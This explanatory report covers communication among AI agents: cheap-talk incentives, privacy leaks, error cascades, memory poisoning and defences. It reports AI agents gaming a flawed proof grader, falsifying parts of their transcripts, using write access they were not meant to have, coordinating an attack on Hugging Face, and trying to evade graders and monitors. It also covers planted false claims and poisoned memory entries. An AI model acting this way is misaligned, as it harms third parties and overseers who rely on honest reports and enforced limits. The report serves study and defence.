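An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so it scores 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that an outside observer can't reconstruct.

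However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results support asking agents for reasons, at least when a wrong prediction would do little harm. But none of the models in this test had an incentive to mislead the predictor, whereas a rental company's agent might have one.

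### Why an agent might misstate its intent

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) sets out the model's mathematics and uses it to test language models.

Applied to the insurance example, let ω be the true risk of theft, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the rental agent knows it. The trip agent chooses an amount of cover, a, and wants it to match the risk. The rental agent earns a commission, so it wants slightly more cover than the customer needs. Their losses are

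trip agent: (a − ω)²  
rental agent: (a − ω − b)²

where b is the rental agent's bias, here 0.1.

The rental agent can't credibly report the exact risk. If the trip agent believed every figure, a rental agent that knew the risk was 0.5 would report 0.6. A trip agent that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the rental agent would report 0.7 instead, and so on.

A vaguer message can be trustworthy. Suppose the rental agent says only "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The trip agent then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the risk is exactly 0.3, the rental agent wants the trip agent to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. At lower risks it prefers 0.15 and at higher risks it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to misreport.

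In general, each range has to be longer than the one before it by 4b, or 0.4 here. If the first has length ℓ, two ranges fill the scale when

ℓ + (ℓ + 0.4) = 1, so ℓ = 0.3.

Three ranges would need a total length of at least 1.2, which doesn't fit, so this conflict of interest allows at most two messages. With a bias of 0.01, the rental agent could use seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the trip agent would learn nothing from its messages.

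Vague reports leave both agents worse off. The trip agent's average loss is about 0.031, compared with zero if it knew the exact risk. The rental agent's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could report the exact risk and the trip agent believed it. The rental company would therefore benefit from a way to make its agent's reports trustworthy.

### What this means for agents that negotiate

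Agents with a common principal have zero bias, so motive gives them no reason to doubt each other's exact figures. An agent dealing with another company should treat precise but unverifiable claims as rough signals. The theory gives no reason to treat reasoning traces differently. If the rental company knows that customers' agents read its agent's traces, it can instruct or train its agent to write traces that encourage customers to buy insurance.

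*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that, in the conflict it models, cheap talk conveys no information when every kind of sender wants the same response. A rental agent's warning that only one car is left has this problem, because the company wants the customer to hurry whether or not the warning is true. The paper also shows that messages can convey some information if they cost some senders slightly more than others. The agent could create such a difference by promising a refund if other cars turn out to be available, since that promise would cost the company more if the warning were false.

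Current language models don't play the game as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role and collected almost 40,000 messages. Under ordinary prompts, the models mostly reported the true state plus their own bias, so a receiver that knew the bias could subtract it to recover the truth. One model often broke the required format, but messages from the other seven carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory's most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

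However, a real rental agent doesn't announce its commission, so the trip agent wouldn't know how much to subtract. The models' openness may also be easy to change. When the prompt stated how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. They can apparently communicate strategically but don't by default, and a company with money at stake could instruct them to.

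### Evidence and commitments

The best remedy for cheap talk is evidence that the receiver can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. Silence then becomes informative. If the rental agent could easily attach police figures and doesn't, the trip agent can suspect that the figures show few thefts. This inference works only if the trip agent knows that the rental agent has the figures.

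A machine-checked proof, like those that let Anthropic's agents reuse each other's theorems, is the clearest case of evidence that an agent can check without trusting the sender. The receiver still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim it needs, and few business claims have proofs. For a car's availability, the nearest equivalent is probably a record straight from the booking system. But even perfect evidence supports only the statement, not the agent's account of its reasons. Police figures can prove that thefts are common even if the agent's real reason for its recommendation is the commission.

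Binding commitments can make an agent's reasons less important. If the rental company must pay $200 when a customer arrives to a locked desk, the trip agent has less need to know why the rental agent said the desk would be open. The payment must cover the customer's loss, and someone must be able to enforce it, which depends on who is legally responsible.

A company could also commit to how its agent reports. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) explains that cheap talk assumes the sender cannot commit to a policy for revealing information, while a rival model, Bayesian persuasion, assumes the sender can do so in advance. A rental company might publish such a policy and let an auditor test its agent against it. This seems more realistic than hoping for honesty, since the company also loses when its agent is vague, but the audit would have to cover the same model and instructions that are used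 with customers.

### Reputation, and messages as data

Reputation is a simpler basis for trust. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, in economic theory, credibility can come from a reliable record, longer conversations and repeated dealings. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Intelligence Out*, Pandey wants agents to build reputations too, but the article reports no measurements of whether this makes them more trustworthy.

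The prospect of future business deters lying much less when lies are rarely discovered. Suppose a false theft warning earns the rental company $30, and each future booking from the trip agent is worth $10 to the company. If the trip agent always discovers the lie and takes its business elsewhere, four expected bookings are enough to deter the lie. If it discovers only one lie in ten, deterrence takes more than 30.

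Reputation should improve what agents say about a rental desk's opening hours much more than what they say about their reasons, because a closed desk is easy to discover while a false motive is very hard to detect. Reputation also attaches to the company's name, and the company can replace the model behind that name overnight. In an open network, participants could also abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one.

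A receiving agent can also protect itself by treating peers' messages as data, not orders, which Claude Code's labels are meant to encourage. If the rental agent tells the trip agent to pay a deposit immediately, the trip agent should treat this as a request and check it against the customer's instructions. But data can still sway a decision. In the tests by Gema and colleagues, models' answers followed the user's apparent preference 58% of the time when the user's message stated it plainly, and 43% of the time when the models had to infer it from raw material returned by a tool. An agent therefore also needs rules about which facts to confirm before it spends money.

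### What agents reveal when they explain themselves

Reasons often contain private information, and agents are poor at separating the two. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran teams of a coordinator and workers through 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and corporate work, and looked for private data that the task didn't require.

| Where they looked | Share with a leak |
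|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a team | 27.2% |
| The team's shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between the team's agents | 68.8% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a team of agents leaked less in its final output than a single agent did, but much more internally. In one health-care workflow, the appointment confirmation was fine, but one agent had sent another the patient's complete medical record. They count unnecessary sharing as a leak even between agents in the same system, which is a strict standard, and they tested models from the time of GPT-4o. The rates may be lower with current models, but a company that checks only final outputs would still miss leaks of this kind.

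Agents leak more private information in longer conversations. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, paired agents that each held private facts about a user, and found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. Reasoning versions of two small Qwen models leaked slightly more than the ordinary versions. The larger model's reasoning version revealed 2.2% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with 1.8% for its ordinary version. Those shares are small, but each user's profile held 147 facts on average. Models that shared more of what the task required also tended to leak more.

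Sending raw traces would add to the problem because they can leak confidential data. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models confidential records with instructions to protect them, then tried to extract the data. Across four model families, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the trace but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B reduced the share of answers that leaked data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked data when the traces were included. These were deliberate attempts, so ordinary use should leak less. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in the trace.

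*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes training models to follow instructions in their reasoning traces as well as in their answers. Until that works reliably, it is safer to keep the trace private and send a separate explanation. But the receiver then has to rely on an explanation written for it, without the trace that may be the best evidence of the sender's real reasons.

Confidentiality can also make agents say false things when they have no motive to deceive. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents with different owners attempt 100 joint tasks while protecting their owners' secrets. Two GPT-5.1 agents finished the task 76% of the time and kept the secrets 73% of the time, but did both only 56% of the time. In a sample of runs across the study, 41% of task failures came from agents inventing details to replace those they couldn't disclose.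 A plain refusal would have been better for the partner, so an owner that restricts what its agent may share should also tell it how to decline.

Agents can sometimes coordinate well while revealing little. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents with private calendars schedule meetings with as little disruption to their users as possible. They warn that when an agent stays silent, the others may lack the information about disruption that they need to share the burden fairly. When some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little and caused the most avoidable disruption. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less but caused the least, although this counts only the meetings it scheduled, and it scheduled fewer than most models did. The other agents need to know how disruptive moving an appointment would be, and an agent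 can tell them that without mentioning that the appointment is with a psychiatrist.

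## How do errors spread through a network of agents?

An agent that accepts a false claim can pass it to other agents, which may build on it and pass it on again. Engineers call this a cascade when the error grows as it spreads. How far it spreads depends mainly on how many agents receive the claim, how readily they accept it, and how often a check catches it first.

### Two simple models

Suppose a job takes 50 steps in a row, each of them 99% reliable, and a failure at any step ruins the result. The chance that all 50 succeed is

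0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Only 61% of jobs succeed, even though each step seems almost perfectly reliable. If each step were 99.9% reliable, 95% of jobs would succeed. Without that improvement, a check that repaired half the errors at each step would raise the success rate from 61% to 78%.

The chain model probably overestimates how often most real work fails. Many errors do no harm, and failures tend to cluster, because one false belief, such as a wrong landing time, can spoil several steps of the same job. But the model also assumes that an error passes to only one agent at a time, and an agent in a network can mislead several others at once.

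Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the rental desk stays open until midnight, and tells k peers. Each peer accepts the claim with probability p, and checks catch a share v of the messages first. The average number of new believers is

k × p × (1 − v).

If an agent passes a false claim to six peers and each has a 0.3 chance of believing it, the agent convinces 1.8 peers on average without checks. If every new believer does the same, the fifth round alone adds about 19 believers (1.8⁵). If checks catch half the messages, the average falls to 0.9 and the claim eventually dies out, because a claim, like a disease, keeps spreading only if each carrier passes it to more than one other on average.

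Even when the figure is just below 1, the claim can mislead several agents before it disappears. At 0.9, it misleads nine others on average (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9). If checks catch three-quarters of the messages, that total falls to 0.8.

A common store changes k because a note in it reaches every agent that reads it, including some that start work weeks later, while a message reaches only the agents the sender writes to. If 100 agents read the note about the rental desk and there are no checks, 30 of them believe it. To bring that number below 1, the readers' own checks would have to stop almost 97% of them from seeing the note. A store does have the advantage that a single check before the note goes in can protect every reader, though all of them are exposed if that check fails.

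### Where the models fall short

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested the effect of k using six copies of Grok 4.3. They planted a false answer in one copy and varied how many neighbours it could reach. On average, it convinced 0.667 of two neighbours, 1.333 of four and 1.667 of five. That is a third each time, which fits the formula with p = 1/3.

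The fit is partly a result of the test's design. Each agent saw a reliability figure for its own source, between 74% and 90%, and a figure of 80% for the false report. The model always chose the report with the higher figure, so only the agents with the two weakest sources could change their minds. The test confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it doesn't show how gullible agents are in ordinary work.

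In 12 of the tasks, Niu and colleagues followed the claim until it stopped spreading, and the results show one way the formula breaks down. The claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. With four neighbours, it had already convinced every agent with a weaker source, so a fifth added nothing. Real agents also differ in what they know, and an error stops spreading when no remaining agents will accept it.

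Repetition, by contrast, makes an agent more likely to accept a claim. If the agent has a 30% chance of accepting the claim each time it hears it (p = 0.3), hearing it from three peers raises the probability to 66% (1 − 0.7³). The true figure may be higher, because repetition can itself act as social reinforcement (*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

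The share of errors that checks catch can also fall over time. In *PROVE* (2026), two agents that reviewed each other's work over many episodes learned to approve it without checking. The rules required them to reject work that came without evidence, but the work was correct in 87% of episodes, so an agent that followed the rules repeatedly got feedback that it had judged wrongly. The habit never appeared in the first episode, so a short trial would have missed it. Further training taught the agents to keep checking, without detectably worsening their performance on their own tasks.

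### The shape of the network

Links between agents spread correct information as well as errors. Niu and colleagues work through an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours for a majority vote among itself and its neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Under their middle assumption about how readily agents accept a false claim, errors start to multiply at 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours works. If agents accept false claims twice as readily, errors multiply even at 16, so no network can reach 90% accuracy without letting errors multiply.

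These numbers are only illustrative, and the vote assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which copies of one model often don't. The calculation also assumes that each new link increases the total amount an agent sends. If an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra links no longer make it easier for an error to spread through the network. Capping how much each agent can send might therefore give some of the same protection as capping how many agents it can reach.

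Experiments point to a similar trade-off. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes tests in which sparse connections weakened the influence of both harmful and useful information. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), accuracy on one benchmark stopped improving at six links and fell with more than seven, probably because the agents had too much to read.

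In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one false claim through six popular frameworks for building agent teams. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions.

| Shape | Frameworks | How the claim spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent after another |
| Star, with a central agent | LangGraph, CrewAI | A sudden jump once the central agent accepted it |
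| Mesh, where agents broadcast | AutoGen, CAMEL | Almost everywhere within three message steps |

In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, even in teams that included a reviewer. But models generally follow their instructions, so an error planted there was likely to spread. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result in most settings, though in one it did 47% of the time. Claims they had made to look credible reached the final result much more often.

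In the star-shaped teams, a claim that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator can catch its workers' mistakes. But no other agent is as well placed to catch mistakes made by the orchestrator.

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a network of agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash, both false claims and sound evidence spread further from central agents than from those at the edge. A developer who can add only one careful check or one especially reliable model should probably put it at the centre.

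### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

Google DeepMind saw an unplanned cascade while studying how agents collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents could post on a public board, message each other directly and read a shared library. The system automatically added every proof that passed the grader to the library. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and that submissions that bypassed the checks would earn no credit.

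In the first 57 minutes the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program that let worthless proofs pass. These proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them and worked out how to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes the group had used it to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
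| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

If the 9% includes the discoverer, then 37 other agents noticed the flaw and 13 of them (about 35%) used it. Most of the agents that knew about the flaw refused to use it, but this made little difference to the outcome because 14 agents were enough to take every remaining problem. The number of agents that adopt an error can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

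Competition seems to have changed some agents' minds about cheating. Each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and then lose it to one that cheated. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, adds that some agents decided the warning about cheating was a bluff because they had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty.

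The agents that objected warned peers, posted alerts on the public board, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and at least one stopped work in protest. But their reports went to a feedback line that nobody monitored during the run. Clark explains that they also had no way to dispute a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. In the formula, v stayed at zero even though a quarter of the agents had detected the fraud.

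The researchers argue that cutting off communication would have been a mistake, because the shared channels also let the agents discover the cheating. The Next Web adds that agents without a channel sometimes build one, as OpenAI's did before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This is a good argument for keeping the board and the messages, but a weaker one for a library that publishes every accepted proof immediately. A short delay and a second check would have slowed the copying while leaving agents free to talk.

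The behaviour recurred in independent runs, but other models may be less easily influenced. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents information about a peer that had broken a rule and gone unpunished. In two of the three set-ups, the model Fable escalated the problem in all 14 such episodes and often treated the information as a trap. In the third, it escalated the problem in only two of seven episodes. Another model, Sol, made no forbidden edits in any set-up. These tests involved one agent at a time, so they don't show what either model would do after watching rivals win by cheating.

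### Contaminated memory

A false note can sit in memory for weeks before an agent needs it for a task. That agent may not question the note, since *AgentCanary* (2026) found that many agents trust whatever they retrieve from memory. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), planted entries influenced other entries in all five memory systems tested. One system, Mem0, stored only 61% of the planted entries, possibly because it loses some detail when it uses a language model to extract facts from each session.

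Contamination can also move between agents through messages, shared files and the data that agents pass to tools, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). The survey describes a 2024 simulation in which a harmful instruction spread through as many as a million agents that talked in random pairs. Those agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, which is long out of date, but the simulation showed that an attacker doesn't have to reach every agent directly.

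Summaries make contamination harder to detect. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents in a chain received summaries of earlier toxic exchanges. The summaries passed a toxicity filter, but the agents that read them wrote more toxic replies than agents that read neutral summaries.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six current models as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Some documents contained false details or instructions, such as a wrong bank account for a supplier, and a later request depended on them. Without a defence, these led to a wrong action in 2% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the difference came from how much the models saved to memory when they read the document, as some saved nearly everything and others very little. Filtering new memory entries by keyword made no difference for any model, because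 the entries that lasted were the model's own notes.

### What provenance labels achieve

A provenance record can be as simple as a label, with software marking everything the user said as trusted and everything from an outside document as untrusted. Motwani compared showing these labels to the model with enforcing them, so that an untrusted note could not trigger a payment or a data transfer until the user confirmed it. The table gives the percentage of planted items that led to a wrong action.

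| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the six models but clearly not enough for the other two. When a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it always chose the trusted one, so the failures came when only the untrusted note was available. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% with a user who approved half of them.

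Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the system remembered it as the user's own. This is tolerable for one assistant, but Llama's version produced about ten confirmation prompts per 100 tasks. At that rate, 1,000 agents doing 100 tasks each would produce nearly 10,000 prompts, too many for anyone to read carefully.

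Labels without enforcement sometimes lower performance more, by up to 30 percentage points. The software merged trusted and untrusted notes on the same topic, and the merged note kept the untrusted label. When that note later expired, the assistant had to ask again for things the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate avoids this.

Labels also have to be hard to forge. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), which used small models, taking each note's origin into account cut the success rate of planted notes from about 80% to zero. The rate rose to as much as 30% when an attacker could make a note look like the agent's own work. An agent that receives notes from another company therefore needs software outside the agents to assign the labels, and preferably the sender's signature too.

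### Checks, quarantine and selective sharing

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks a note when an agent writes or retrieves it, when it moves from private memory to a shared store, and when a different agent reuses it. The guard scores each note on signs such as an unverified source or wording that pushes a particular answer. It quarantines suspicious notes, which the system keeps but no agent can use.

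On one set of tasks, checking at all four points stopped planted notes 88.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% when the same scoring applied only at retrieval. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the guard adjusted each note's trust score using the benchmark's correct answers, which a company wouldn't have for real work, and the simulated attackers had no information about the guard.

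Such checks can add little overhead. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out a loss of a few points. However, one defence, which filtered memories as the agent read them, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 of the withheld memories found that only two had been withheld for a good reason.

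Provenance checks didn't hinder work in Bhowmik's test because they never blocked anything. They did hinder Motwani's assistant because it kept receiving genuine facts by email. They would presumably hinder an agent that works mainly with other companies even more, since almost everything it learns comes from outside.

Agents can share less without performing worse if they choose well what to share. In *Forget to Improve*, agents that passed on only their most valuable notes did as well as agents that broadcast everything, with a third of the traffic. Cutting links without checking what they carry removes useful information along with the errors.

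### Blocking and undoing an error

Xie and colleagues placed a checking program between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that fit the record pass. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds back the message and returns it with the evidence for the sender to rewrite. It can either label uncertain claims and let them through or verify them first. The table shows averages from tests with planted false claims. Tokens and time are per usable result that doesn't contain the planted claim.

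| Method | Runs that kept the claim out of the result | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Label uncertain claims | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Verify uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

Verifying only the central agents' claims seems the better choice for most work, because verifying everything costs almost twice as much and adds only one percentage point. Some results were weaker than the averages, including 77% in one test with LangGraph, even with full verification. The program could also check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and many real tasks have no equivalent.

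Detecting false claims barely helped unless the program could also block them. When Xie and colleagues let it screen claims but not block them, it kept the false claim out of 3% of results, compared with 2% with no defence, and used almost five times as many tokens. This matches what happened to the objectors in DeepMind's experiment. Two other defences blocked too much. They kept the claim out of more than three-quarters of results, but mostly by disrupting the work, so fewer than one run in six produced a clean, usable result.

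Sending a message back before anyone acts on it is much easier than undoing an error that other agents have already used. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step after 3.9. To undo such an error, a system has to identify which notes, conclusions and actions depended on the false claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists this kind of recovery as an open problem. Motwani found that removing everything from a malicious source worked only if the assistant had kept the source's label in its notes. Some actions, such as paying for a non-refundable room, can't be reversed.

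A second DeepMind study let the agents themselves retract proofs and expel offenders, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). It ran more than 200 simulations, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures, mostly using Gemini 4 models. When agents lacked these powers, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, similar to the 34 out of 71 (48%) in the first experiment. When they had them, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents.

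The juries stopped working when dishonest agents made up about half of the group and acted together, because they could then take over the juries and expel the honest agents. Juries that were independent of the group, or made up of designated "police" agents, resisted better. Only 14% of the agents cheated in the first experiment, so ordinary juries might have worked there. But copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation, so an operator can't count on the dishonest agents staying in the minority.

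## Can people follow what agents say to each other?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in under a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the messages were in near-English, so people could in principle have followed them. But OpenAI's staff had seen a similar board earlier without realising what it meant, and the investigators who later studied the July board had to leave most of the reading to AI.

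### What the agents told each other

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to obtain a secret string of characters, called the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

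Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on one of them started the board on 8 July by writing a message into the name of a folder in a shared store of software packages: "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It was asking for ideas because no other part of the program used ("consumed") the output of the faulty code, so the agent couldn't use the flaw to get the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

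Wijk and colleagues sorted the traffic from 7 to 13 July by type.

| What agents posted | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as telling others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Much of the information was about ways to cheat. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool one, and many attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about it. A shared false belief led to far more damage here than in the debates that end in a wrong answer.

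The board also changed whose work the agents did. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

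The agents did sometimes restrain each other. One asked the board about emailing a real researcher for access to a dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent objected. But no agent alerted a human, so people can't count on agents to tell them when a conversation has gone wrong. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human, and some agents reported their concerns to the board instead.

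### Why people noticed late

The delay had little to do with obscure language. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents had improvised a board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought down the package store. OpenAI replaced the store, erasing the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day.

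At that point, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the board or see why agents' messages mattered. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, about suspicious activity in its own systems, and connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI already used AI to monitor models' reasoning traces, but it had concentrated on internal coding work, not tests like this one. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after seeing the incident, which makes the claim easier to satisfy. An earlier alert might not have helped, because the staff who investigated the June alert found the board and let the test continue. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging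 Face Attack*, count three times when OpenAI detected a problem but dismissed it or failed to escalate it.

### Pooled answers on a public wiki

Before the July attack, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had posted messages to each other on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. The researchers who discovered this counted 18,000 posts, according to Clark. The agents' task involved looking things up online. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them, yet they found a way to post on the wiki, where they asked for answers and pooled their results.

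Time pressure may have encouraged them. Willison, a software developer who examined the messages, thinks the tasks had a time limit and agents left answers to help each other finish. TechSpot reports that some agents received questions others had already answered, so they could reply almost immediately without doing the research. A test score obtained this way is a poor measure of what an agent can do by itself. The posts appeared under 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but agents chose their own names, so this isn't a reliable count of agents.

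Anyone could read these messages, and a moderator who saw them began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. An agent noticed and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The researchers report that OpenAI found out about the activity in June and that it fell sharply a day later. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the public learned of it in September and that OpenAI confirmed it only after a Reuters report.

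Other researchers then found more than 100 messages from agents on simple text-sharing sites, where the agents were working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa (Fortune, 2026). A company that monitors only its own systems could miss conversations like these, even when they are in plain language on a public page.

### Too much to read

One person could read every message on the July board in about ten working weeks, spending 20 seconds on each. Reading the reasoning behind the messages would take far longer, because many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65 years of full-time work.

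Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. They missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under the label "isolated diagnostics", and the analyzing agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

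The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying but say they might not have noticed if it had. A different model would have been a better choice.

The investigators also worked from incomplete records at first. The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their first two visits turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. They got a nearly complete set on the third visit and learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts showed a made-up result for at least one action. All the cases they found were small experiments, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

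Most of the files were compressed archives that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so much of the traffic wasn't readable text. The investigators identified 5,855 files in the full record, including some from after 13 July. They decoded 4,489 and inspected far fewer. An overseer who read only the text messages would have missed the tools and notes that agents were sharing.

### Ordinary words with private meanings

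The agents used the word "poisoned" constantly. A security engineer would probably take it to mean that someone had tampered with a file. On the board, it usually meant that an agent had seen its flag by cheating, and the agents thought this meant it could never pass honestly. But in at least one message, an agent used "poison" in something like the engineer's sense, for planting modified programs in the package store. A keyword search would have mixed up the two meanings.

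Names also caused confusion. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they discovered that it was the name of the agent that had started the board, and that a successor had reused the name. They never worked out what some phrases meant, such as one message's suggestion to find a way to "bind" a forgery to something else.

Other agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, copies of one model can leave out a lot that a human reader would need. Agents from different developers might have to spell out more, which would make their messages longer but easier for people to follow.

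The agents seem to have developed private meanings because they were writing hastily and had limited space in folder names. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding anything from people, though the agents often planned how to get past automatic checks. A short glossary would have made much of the board readable, but someone would have had to work out each meaning from the transcripts and update the glossary as the agents coined new terms.

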